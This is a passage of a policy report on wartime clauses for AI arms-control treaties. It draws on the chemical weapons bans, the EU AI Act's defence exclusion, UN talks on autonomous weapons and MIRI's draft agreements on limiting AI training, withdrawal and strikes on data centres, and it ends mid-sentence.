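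Article 4 of the covenant is the most carefully limited of the three. It allows derogation, meaning a temporary departure from some duties, but only as far as the emergency strictly requires. The state must not discriminate solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion, and must immediately inform the other parties which provisions it has set aside and why. Ukraine gave such notices after the invasion of 2022. Even in war, no state may derogate from these provisions:

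- the right to life
- the ban on torture, cruel treatment and medical experiments without consent
- the ban on slavery and servitude
- the ban on imprisoning people merely because they cannot fulfil a contract
- the ban on retroactive criminal punishment
- the right to recognition as a person before the law
- freedom of thought, conscience and religion.

The covenant's list of rights that cannot be suspended includes a ban on imprisonment for debt, which seems less important than the bans on torture and slavery. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, explained in 2001 that some rights are on the list because no emergency could make it necessary to suspend them. Drafters of an AI treaty could use this as a second test for which duties to protect. Some duties might be too important to suspend, while others, such as keeping a record of large training runs, might interfere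 so little with fighting that no war could justify dropping them.

All of these clauses, including the naval ones, give a government that wants relief a reason to announce that a war or emergency exists rather than deny it. This is a practical advantage over a clause that tightens in war.

### From a ban on use to a ban on possession

On the same day in 1922, the same five powers signed a second treaty that instead restricted their conduct in war. It prohibited submarine attacks on merchant ships and the use of poison gas, but left the powers free to make the gas. Salmond doubted whether any such rule would restrain a state in the "grim necessity of war". The treaty never took effect because France did not ratify it, but governments reused the gas ban in the Geneva Protocol of 1925 and extended it to bacteriological weapons.

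The Geneva Protocol applies only to use in war, and only between its parties. Many states joined on condition that they could use gas if an enemy used it first, so for them the treaty banned only first use. They could also keep large stocks ready. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran in the 1980s, although all four states had joined.

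The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 went much further, binding its parties "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 uses the words "never under any circumstances" and bans use and military preparations for use as well as development and possession. Under either treaty, a party cannot keep a stock for retaliation, whatever its enemy does. Parties can still withdraw, but war does not suspend the bans for a state that remains a party.

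Much of the effect of a ban on possession comes before a war. The Geneva Protocol banned the use of gas but not its possession, so a general losing a battle had to decide not to use gas that was already in the depot. If a state has destroyed its stocks and closed its factories, it must rebuild both before it can use gas on a large scale, and the enemy may notice. The Washington Treaty relied on the same kind of delay by capping battleship construction in peacetime.

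The Chemical Weapons Convention also contains a rule that is stricter in war than in peace. Police may use tear gas and other riot control agents for law enforcement, but Article I(5) prohibits parties from using them "as a method of warfare", for example to drive enemy soldiers out of a trench. This is a useful model for AI deployment because it bans the use of a common product in warfare without banning the product itself.

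### Why states banned gas but only limited battleships

The most important difference is military value. In 1922 a battle fleet was the main protection for Britain's trade and for Japan's position in the Pacific, and nothing else could fully replace it. Biological weapons spread unpredictably and could infect the side that used them. When President Richard Nixon renounced them in 1969, the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Gas was more useful on the battlefield, but masks and protective suits reduced its effect, and a state attacked with it could reply with other weapons.

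Moral revulsion also mattered. The 1922 gas ban declared that world opinion had "justly condemned" such weapons, while Salmond insisted that the naval limits had "no ethical significance" and that every state kept the right to defend itself at sea. But revulsion alone was not enough to make states give up their chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention came sixty-eight years after the Geneva Protocol, and for much of that time the United States and the Soviet Union held tens of thousands of tons of chemical agents. They agreed to give these up only as the Cold War ended and each had less reason to fear the other.

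A total ban is also simpler than a ratio. The naval powers had to agree how many tons each deserved, and Japan eventually rejected its share. With a limit of zero, no state gets a smaller allowance than a rival, and any hidden stock is a breach. But simplicity does not guarantee compliance. The Soviet Union ran a vast secret biological weapons programme after joining the 1972 convention, which has no inspectors. The chemical convention has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which by July 2023 had confirmed the destruction of all declared stockpiles.

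Governments currently seem to want advanced AI much as they once wanted battleships, and they also want it for science, business and administration. A cap on AI models would be more likely to last through a war if governments came to see models above the cap as dangerous to whoever builds them, as they did with biological weapons. Until then, defence ministries will probably ask for a clause that suspends the cap in wartime.

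### The chemical ban in Syria, Ukraine and Sudan

Syria had joined the Geneva Protocol but not the Chemical Weapons Convention when a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, in August 2013. Syria joined the convention within weeks, under threat of American air strikes, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but it had not declared everything. International investigators later held the Syrian government responsible for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and a chlorine attack that killed 43 people in Douma in 2018.

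The other parties suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but this did little to punish Bashar al-Assad's government. After Assad fell in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors in, and the OPCW said it wanted to examine more than 100 suspected sites.

In Ukraine, most of the evidence concerns riot control agents. In three reports between November 2024 and June 2025, the OPCW confirmed the tear gas CS in samples from the front line, but it did not say who had used it. The United States accused Russia in May 2024 of also using chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War. Dutch and German intelligence agencies said in July 2025 that Russian use had become widespread, and that Russian troops used the gas to drive soldiers out of cover and shoot them. Russia denies this and accuses Ukraine of similar attacks. The United States also concluded in 2025 that Sudan's army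 had used chemical weapons in 2024, which Sudan denies.

These cases show serious breaches, but the ban has held better than the naval limits did in 1939. No government has claimed that war released it from the convention, and the accused states deny using the weapons rather than defend a right to them. No army in these wars has used gas on the scale of the First World War or Iraq's attacks on Iran. It is uncertain how much of this limited use is due to the convention, since drones and artillery often kill more reliably than gas.

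The ban on chemical weapons has been weakest for chemicals that also have legal uses. Inspectors could supervise the destruction of Syria's declared sarin ingredients, but Syria still needed chlorine to treat water, and police forces around the world buy tear gas. A wartime limit on AI would face this problem from the start, because the same data centre can train a medical model one month and a military one the next.

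## Rules on military AI and their exemptions

None of the main rules on AI becomes stricter when a war begins. The European rules exclude military use in both peace and war, and the United States can waive part of its policy on autonomous weapons when a military need is urgent. Armies at war are adopting AI quickly, but in November 2026, after twelve years of discussing autonomous weapons, governments could not agree to start negotiating a treaty on them.

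### Evidence from Ukraine and Iran

Russia and Ukraine both jam the radio links that pilots use to steer small drones. A drone that loses its link often misses, so engineers have added software that guides it over the last stretch after the pilot has picked a target. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, estimated in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 to 70–80 per cent. Armies need such software much less in peacetime, when nobody is jamming their drones, so this is fairly good evidence that the war is driving adoption.

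It is much harder to confirm that any drone in Ukraine has chosen a human target by itself. Wreckage rarely shows whether an operator approved the attack, and manufacturers have a commercial reason to exaggerate what their products can do.

In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, most of the evidence on AI concerns software that helps people select targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, published in November 2026, reported that Palantir's Maven system had helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Planners probably prepared many of the targets before the war, and many teams probably worked at once, so the average does not show how long anyone spent checking each target.

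AI's role in the war as a whole is much better documented than its role in the strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had published no findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, but said a human makes the final decision.

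### Laws that leave out defence

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the most detailed AI law in force, but Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company runs them. The Act's preamble describes public international law as the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force, though most of the relevant treaties do not mention AI.

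The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If an army gives its image-recognition software to the border police, the Act applies to the police's use. A company that sells one system to both hospitals and armies must comply with the Act, although the armies' own use remains exempt.

Article 2(3) also refers to AI *systems*, while the Act has separate duties for general-purpose *models*. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and the developer must assess and reduce that risk. A company that sells such a model in Europe would probably still have those duties even if some of its customers were defence ministries, but a ministry that trained a model for its own forces would not have them.

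The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened an AI convention for signature in 2024. Article 3(4) excludes matters of national defence because the organisation's 1949 founding statute puts defence outside its powers. A party also need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security, but those activities must still be consistent with international law, including human rights law.

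Both exclusions apply in peacetime as well as in war, so the outbreak of war does not trigger them. War can still reduce what the laws cover, because a country at war shifts more of its AI work into defence. For example, if a firm stops selling drone software to farmers and sells it only to the army, the AI Act no longer covers that software, even though no one has suspended the law. If an AI treaty copied the defence exclusion, its parties could loosen their own limits by reclassifying projects as defence work.

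The main international text that does address military AI is voluntary. The United States launched its political declaration on responsible military use of AI at The Hague in February 2023. Its practices and principles were based largely on Pentagon policy, Breaking Defense (2023) reported. The final version has ten measures, which the United States described to the UN in 2024 as covering the full range of military uses. The measures call on governments, for example, to have senior officials oversee high-consequence applications, test systems throughout their lives, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

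More than fifty states had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. It has no exception for war and needs none, because it is not legally binding.

### Directive 3000.09 and urgent military need

The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which it first issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. The directive allows these weapons but requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which need not mean that a person approves each shot.

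Most weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action need approval from senior officials twice. Before formal development begins, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the project. Before the armed forces field the weapon, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. Some defensive systems are exempt, such as ship guns that shoot down incoming missiles under an operator's supervision.

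The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but not the legal review. The drafters decided in advance which duty would still apply in an emergency, as with the two protected articles of the Washington Naval Treaty.

The directive allows a waiver for urgent need even without a war, though war is the most likely source of such a need. A government that expected a war could use the waiver, so it is broader than a clause that depends on armed conflict. The official who grants it belongs to the department that wants the weapon. That may be acceptable in an internal policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite at any time. In a treaty, other governments would want at least prompt notice of each waiver and a full review within a fixed time.

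### The draft rules on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention has 128 parties and covers each type of weapon in a separate protocol, and each protocol binds only the states that join it. A 1995 protocol banned blinding lasers before any army had used them, and campaigners want the same for the most dangerous autonomous weapons.

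On 4 September 2026 a group of government experts adopted a report with the elements of a possible set of rules. Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and attack a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. This description excludes cases where the people planning or carrying out the attack choose the specific target and the timing.

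The description therefore excludes a missile that a crew fires at a particular ship but covers a drone that searches an area for any radar and attacks the first one it finds. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained the difference just before the report's adoption, in a session that the United Nations transcribed. People can choose a group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation, but if they name only a class of targets and the system picks from it, the system counts as autonomous.

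*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by the lawyer Aurel Sari, finds the agreed description of these weapons broader than it looks. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covered only a "functionally integrated" combination of components. In Sari's example, that wording would have excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without the data. The agreed wording requires only that the components operate together, so it might include a sensor or a piece of software that sometimes sends data to a weapon. States might then have to carry out legal reviews of equipment that nobody regards as a weapon.

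The change matters for software like Maven. Such software would not make a weapon autonomous as long as people approve each strike, but it could become part of an autonomous weapon if forces connected it to drones that attack without an operator.

The agreed elements would require human command and control over these weapons. States should limit the types of target and the scale, length and area of an operation, and should be able to stop or disable a weapon. They should also guard against biased data and against operators trusting the machine too readily. They cannot transfer responsibility to the machine. Most of these duties concern attacks, so they would apply mainly once fighting had started. But the limits need only be appropriate, and a means of stopping the weapon is required only where feasible, so commanders would have considerable freedom.

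The experts' earlier drafts were stronger. During the final week, Human Rights Watch urged states to adopt the text as it stood or strengthen it, but according to Austria, a few delegations demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. On the final day, diplomats told Reuters that American and Russian opposition had put the whole text in doubt (Le Poidevin). The following week, Brazil complained that the report no longer referred to reliability, predictability and traceability, and that it did not recognise the existing ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, transcript).

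### Who wants a treaty, and why others object

Counts of support for a treaty vary because they measure different things. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts more than 70 states that accepted the experts' draft as a basis for negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's total halfway through the November conference. In a UN General Assembly committee, 163 states voted on 29 October 2026 to urge the CCW's parties to begin negotiations. That resolution left open whether the result should be binding, so 98 is the better guide to support for a treaty.

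The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against the resolution. China was among the nine states that abstained. It had told the September meeting that it supported continuing to develop rules within the CCW and wanted a mandate acceptable to everyone.

Russia argued at the same meeting that humanitarian law already applies in full to autonomous weapons, and that it had heard no convincing reason for further limits. It claimed that these weapons could reduce the harm of war. It accepted the need for human control but wanted each state to decide its form.

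The United States gave more detailed reasons in a working paper of 4 November. It preferred a non-binding text because governments could update it as technology and military practice changed, and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal restrictions. In 2023 American officials had feared that a treaty would hold back the countries that obeyed it.

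In earlier rounds, Israel similarly argued that existing law was sufficient and that autonomous weapons could have humanitarian advantages. Turkey joined the September consensus but opposed using the report as the basis for a binding instrument. It also insisted that nothing in the text should oblige a state to share source code or training data. That objection would be a serious obstacle for an AI treaty, since inspectors might need both.

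Some governments without a fixed objection are also cautious. Singapore said that many see a binding instrument as the gold standard, but doubted that one would be effective if the states with the most advanced autonomous weapons stayed out. India warned against stigmatising the technology and pointed out that states face different threats.

Supporters reply that general rules are not enough. Austria fears that each country will interpret existing law differently, and the ICRC wants two specific bans, one on autonomous weapons that target people and one on those whose behaviour users cannot predict. The second ban is easier to defend because it would mostly spell out what existing law implies. A commander who cannot predict what a weapon will do will find it very hard to judge whether an attack will be proportionate. The first ban would go beyond existing humanitarian law, which lets soldiers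 attack enemy combatants.

The American argument about flexibility has some force, since the experts needed three years to produce non-binding elements, and military AI changed a good deal in that time. But the same flexibility would let a state abandon a non-binding text during a war. A CCW protocol would fall under the convention's limits on withdrawal, so a party could not leave in the middle of a war with another state.

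### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties began their five-yearly review conference in Geneva on 16 November 2026. In October the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the committee on autonomous weapons, had proposed negotiating a protocol by 2028 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the meeting, and the parties never adopted one, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). In September, Russia had already objected to campaign groups and other observers using CCW meetings to make what it called politicised accusations against states, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026).

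Løvold, whose newsletter openly favours a treaty, gives the fullest account of the bargaining. A clear majority backed Schialer's plan early in the week, but by Thursday evening delegates had put its main provisions in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday they considered a "framework protocol", then a protocol, then an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts.

At about two on Saturday morning, the text still required the parties to "negotiate" an instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, the text used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions. Delegates had heard that the Russian negotiators had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

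The adopted final document gives the experts until 2028. In Japan, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) compares its terms with the main proposals.

| Proposal | Result | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
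| Schialer | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

Under the mandate, the experts will write an instrument that specifies how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should carry out their duties. They will also consider whether the law needs codifying or developing further. Their report must recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. They meet first from 1 to 5 March 2027 and again from 30 August to 3 September.

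The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the decision a significant step forward (statement reproduced in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The ICRC called it a missed opportunity, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, called it "an empty agreement". There is some progress, because the previous mandate was only for elements of an instrument and the new one is for the instrument itself. But the experts must work by consensus, so any party can block a recommendation for a protocol in 2028. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weak outcome to opposition from major arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel.

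States that want binding rules sooner could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did in 1997. Løvold thinks they now have to. South Africa wants negotiations but warned in September that moving the talks elsewhere would deepen divisions. 日本時事新聞 says that a treaty without the United States, China, Russia and North Korea would bind Japan while leaving its neighbours' weapons unregulated.

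A separate treaty would probably be stricter, since no single government could veto its text. But a party that went to war with Russia would be bound by a ban on a weapon that Russia was free to use, much as Ukraine was with mines.

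## When a wartime clause in an AI treaty would take effect

No government has proposed a treaty text that limits AI training, so the best texts for testing a wartime clause come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants states to stop the development of superintelligent AI. The first, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) revised that draft in November 2025.

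Both drafts would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, move large groups of AI chips into monitored sites and restrict research that makes AI more capable. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, and that danger would continue during a war.

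The web draft has no wartime clause, and the November version does not add one to its articles on training, decision-making, protective actions, amendment or withdrawal. MIRI was still referring readers to the November version in May 2026, and the proposal appeared in conference proceedings that July as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026). The omission may come from the treaties used as models. The withdrawal article follows the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has no clause preventing withdrawal during a war.

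### How a state could leave

Both drafts have unlimited duration. A party may withdraw on twelve months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the agreement's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. An invasion alone might not be related to AI, but a belligerent could easily claim that its enemy was training a forbidden model, and no one else would have to agree.

During the notice year, the departing state must help inspectors confirm that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. It must hand over its chipmaking equipment and every cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or make them permanently inoperable. Anything it hands over goes to a place outside its territory that the agreement's council approves. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond the withdrawal rules they found in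 earlier treaties.

Few governments would give up their AI chips during a war. The text also does not require a state to remove its chips before withdrawing. A state that refused to remove them would be in breach for a year and then out of the agreement with its data centres intact, although other states could still act against it.

Scher and colleagues list stronger deterrents that they left out of the draft. For example, the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chip clusters, or they could put important data centres in third countries. The switches would be dangerous in a war between the two countries, because each would have a reason to use its switch on the first day and to disable the other's switch in its own data centres before then.

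Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, would make leaving much easier by requiring only four months' notice. He assumes that China and the members of NATO sign, while some states with weaker AI programmes stay out. One of those outsiders might then buy enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and start to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the notice period would end before the outsider could overtake the parties. Only about 28 per cent of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had notice periods of four months or less.

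If no outsider could develop frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party to a treaty without such a clause has no right to withdraw unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies that right.

Finke's reasoning suits a threat from outside the treaty in peacetime. In a war the threat may come from another party, and four months is short enough for a belligerent to leave and still train a model for use in the fighting. His agreement would also end after five years unless the parties extended it. Two states at war in the fifth year would probably not agree to an extension, so the limits would lapse, much as the 1936 naval treaty did in 1942. Finke mentions the nuclear ban treaty's bar on leaving during a war but does not propose one for AI.

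### Four possible triggers

Neither MIRI nor Finke proposes a wartime trigger, so the comparison, model clause and safeguards below are original to this report. The table assumes that every state has joined, which is the goal of both MIRI drafts.

| Trigger | War in Ukraine | 2026 Iran war | US–China war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any armed conflict involving a party | On | On | On |
| Armed conflict between parties | On | On | On |
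| Armed conflict involving a state with large AI computing capacity | Probably off | On, because of the United States | On |
| Council decision, November 2025 draft | The United States or China could block it | The United States or China could block it | The United States or China could block it |
| Council decision, web draft | Needs a majority of the council | Needs a majority of the council | Needs a majority of the council |

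If any armed conflict involving a party triggered the clause, it would be in effect almost permanently, because some government is nearly always fighting another state or an armed group. If the clause then bound every party, the wartime limit would become the normal limit, and the drafters might as well apply it from the start.

A wartime clause could instead bind only the state that is fighting, but this would affect the two leading AI powers very unevenly. American forces have fought armed groups abroad in most years since 2001, while China's last full-scale war was in 1979. The United States would therefore be agreeing to a stricter cap that applied to itself in most years but rarely to its main rival.

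A clause triggered only by conflict between treaty parties would be narrower because it leaves out civil wars, but its effect depends on which states join. Under Finke's assumed membership, the war in Ukraine would not trigger the clause, since neither Russia nor Ukraine belongs to NATO. The Iran war would not either, because the United States would be the only treaty party fighting. A government that expected to fight might stay out of the treaty to avoid the clause, though under MIRI's drafts it would then lose access to AI chips.

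A trigger based on computing capacity needs a reliable measure, and the drafts already provide one. They require each party to submit a register of its chip clusters within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force and update it at least every 90 days. The drafters could set the threshold at, for example, a tenth of all registered capacity. They should use the last register from before the fighting, so that a government cannot avoid the clause by moving chips abroad. They would also have to decide whether to count chips that a country's companies control in other states. Russia and Ukraine would probably fall well below a tenth. The United States would be far above it, so any war it fought would trigger the clause, including wars against armed groups unless the drafters excluded them.

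The fourth option leaves the decision to the treaty's council. In the November draft, the council initially consists of the United States and China, and it acts only by consensus. Neither country would be likely to vote for a stricter limit on itself while at war. The council that lists cultural property bars members at war from voting on sites their conflict affects, but a similar rule here would leave no members to vote if the United States and China fought each other.

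The council in If Anyone Builds It has fifteen members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats but no veto, and eight votes would be enough for most decisions at a full meeting. The council could therefore impose wartime limits on the United States over its objection, which is a good reason to think the United States would not agree to such a council.

Both drafts contain an emergency power that could work as a short wartime clause. The director-general, who heads the technical staff, can change the FLOP thresholds immediately if inaction poses a security risk. The change lasts thirty days, which would cover the critical first weeks of a war, and then needs the council's approval. But in the November draft either council member can veto the technical staff's decisions, and it is unclear whether a veto could cancel an emergency change before the thirty days are up.

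### An automatic start and a vote to stop

A training cap comes under the most pressure when the enemy can also train a very capable model. The war with Iran gave the United States much less reason to race for a larger model than a war with China would. The best trigger for tighter training limits is therefore an armed conflict between two parties that each hold a large share of the world's AI computing capacity. Unlike the wars in Ukraine and Iran, a US–China war would trigger the limits, and the same limits would bind both sides from the same moment.

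Limits on how armies use AI in combat could take effect at a lower threshold of conflict, because a faulty targeting system can kill civilians in any war. The Geneva Conventions also impose different duties at different thresholds.

The stricter training limits should start automatically, and the council's role should be to end them. A veto would then keep the limits in place instead of blocking them. The Security Council took this approach with Iran in Resolution 2231 of 2015, under which UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. They returned in September 2025, although Russia and China say the procedure was invalid.

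States outside the conflict would need a say in that vote. Article 8 of the International Law Commission's 2011 articles on treaties and armed conflict allows states at war with each other to agree to modify a treaty during the conflict. The council in the November draft can also amend the whole agreement by consensus. If the United States and China were at war and both wanted larger models, they could together lift everyone's limits, and the other parties could not stop them.

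Even with an automatic trigger, states could dispute when a war has begun. Turkey did not recognise a war between Russia and Ukraine in 2014 but did in 2022, and a council member would have a much stronger interest in delay than Turkey had. The director-general could publish a finding on the facts within 48 hours. The finding would not be subject to a veto, but a majority of the parties outside the conflict could reverse it.

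Taiwan is the hardest case for the combined trigger. Suppose China blockades the island and the United States sends it weapons but does not fight. The International Law Commission thought that a blockade should count as an armed conflict even if nobody fires a shot. But this conflict would not be between two parties to the treaty. Taiwan could not join as a state without China's consent, and supplying weapons would not make the United States a belligerent. So China and the United States could both keep training AI under the peacetime limits while a conflict threatened the island that makes most of the world's AI chips.

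Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the agreement's principles, as it has with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The drafters could then expand the list of triggering events to include a blockade of any territory that applies the agreement. But China might refuse to sign a clause so plainly about Taiwan. Without the blockade trigger, the clause would take effect only when the American and Chinese militaries used force against each other, which could be weeks too late.

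### Protective actions

MIRI's drafts would let parties attack data centres. Under Article XII, a party with credible evidence that a state or other group is developing superintelligence or is about to may take "Protective Actions" to stop it. These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and destroying AI hardware by military force. Except in emergencies, states must first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. The target may be a party or a state that never joined.

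The article requires any action to be necessary and proportionate, and the acting state must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping. That state may not annex territory or use the action to change a government. The council reviews each action afterwards, but in the November draft a finding against the United States or China would apparently need that state's agreement.

Such strikes are also possible without a treaty. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an earlier proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the attempt.

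Under Article XII of the November draft, parties agree not to treat a proper protective action as aggression and not to retaliate. Such an action could still start an armed conflict despite that promise. Under the ICRC's test, a missile strike on another state's data centre starts one immediately, but a cyber operation that only disables the chips might not.

The promise would also not bind a target outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent for protective actions. Iran responded by firing missiles at Israel and an American base in Qatar.

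Once a strike has started a conflict, the attacker must follow the law on attacks as well as Article XII. The draft is too loose here because it requires states to minimise harm to civilians only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". Protocol I's rule on proportionality has no such exception for mission requirements. The difference could easily matter, since many data centres also run ordinary services, such as hospital records.

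A protective action could also set off the wartime clause. If any armed conflict were enough to do so, a state that bombed an illegal data centre would have to cut its own training. This would discourage enforcement, so the drafters might want to exempt protective actions. But the acting state writes its own statement of purpose, so any government planning a war against an AI power could then call its first strikes protective and stay under the looser peacetime limits.

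Having no exemption would be safer. Under the combined trigger, only a strike by one major AI power on another would start the tighter limits, and those limits would end soon after a short operation. A government that thinks superintelligence is dangerous enough to justify bombing a rival should be able to accept a pause in its own training.

### A model exit lock

The following clause could be added to the withdrawal article of either MIRI draft. It is an illustration and does not come from any published text.

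1. A Party's withdrawal does not take effect while that Party is engaged in an armed conflict with another State, nor until inspectors certify that it has removed or disabled its chips as this Article requires.
2. This Agreement does not expire during such a conflict, and no Party to the conflict may suspend any part of it.
3. Paragraphs 1 and 2 bind a Party that is acting in self-defence, whoever began the conflict and whatever breaches its enemy commits.
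4. If a State enters an armed conflict with a Party within two years after its withdrawal takes effect, the wartime limits in this Agreement bind it until that conflict ends.

Paragraph 1 applies the test at the end of the notice period, as most modern exit locks do, and its phrase "an armed conflict" covers a second war that begins before the first is over. Making withdrawal depend on the chips closes the gap in MIRI's text. Paragraph 1 excludes civil wars and fights with armed groups because otherwise the United States might rarely be free to leave. Paragraph 2 bans suspension because Ukraine used it to get out of the Mine Ban Convention.

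A state challenging the lock would most likely invoke self-defence. The International Law Commission's Article 14 allows states to suspend treaties in self-defence, but that right does not override provisions designed for armed conflict, and paragraph 3 explicitly places the lock among those provisions.

A state under attack could also argue that its right of self-defence under the UN Charter overrides the lock. Article 103 of the Charter gives Charter obligations priority over other treaties, and the International Law Commission's commentary refers to the "rights and obligations" in the Charter. This argument is weak, because Article 103 itself mentions only obligations. Self-defence also does not release a state from the ban on chemical weapons.

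The parties could make the agreement harder to suspend after a war begins. Under Article 12 of the Commission's text, a state loses any right to suspend a treaty because of a conflict if, knowing the facts, it agrees that the treaty continues or acts as though it does. The director-general could ask each belligerent to confirm within two weeks that the agreement still applies. A state that did not answer but kept submitting its chip registers might still lose the right. If a belligerent gave notice of suspension instead, other parties should object quickly, because under Article 9 an objection leaves the matter unresolved until the states settle it.

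Early withdrawal is a more serious problem, because only the attacker knows when the war will start. Suppose state A plans to invade state B on 2 May, and the treaty has Finke's four-month notice period and an ordinary exit lock. A gives notice on 1 January and is free on 1 May. A attacks B the next day, and the lock keeps B bound for the whole war.

Paragraph 4 prevents this by keeping the wartime limits in force for A. It is lawful because Article 70 of the Vienna Convention releases a departing state from future duties unless the treaty provides otherwise. A might still not comply. A longer notice period of twelve months would also help by giving B and its allies much more warning.

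A state that fears invasion might also leave early, as Poland and the Baltic states left the Mine Ban Convention. Those states could make mines once they had left. Under MIRI's rules, a state would lose its large chip clusters as it withdrew, so it would gain very little by leaving lawfully. It would do better to stay in and cheat, or never to join. This withdrawal rule would therefore achieve little without inspectors who could find a secret data centre.

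Finke fairly objects that a state becomes more likely to violate an agreement if a clause of this kind leaves it too little freedom to change its mind. The treaty could at least limit the clause to the training cap, inspections and chip registers, so that governments could still suspend lesser duties during a war.

### Starting a clash to freeze a rival

A clause that tightens automatically could tempt a weaker state to provoke a stronger rival, without intending to fight a war, just to restrict the rival's AI training. For example, if North Korea shelled an American warship, a clause that any armed conflict could trigger would restrict American training. North Korea would have few large training runs of its own to lose.

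The existing rules on aggression do not cover an aggressor that would benefit from a treaty continuing and becoming stricter. The International Law Commission's Article 15 only stops an aggressor from leaving or suspending a treaty.

With the combined trigger, China could still set off the clause, but North Korea could not, because it lacks the computing capacity. Finke puts the American lead over China in AI at about seven months, so a freeze of that length might erase that lead if China trained in secret while inspectors held the United States to the limit. The United States could also provoke a clash if it thought China was about to overtake it.

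Neither side is likely to start a fight only to trigger the freeze, since a clash between nuclear powers could escalate far beyond a dispute over training runs. The greater risk is that a clash begins for some other reason, perhaps between ships in the South China Sea, and the side that gains from the freeze then has less reason to end the fighting.

The drafters could reduce that risk by having the limits take effect in two steps:

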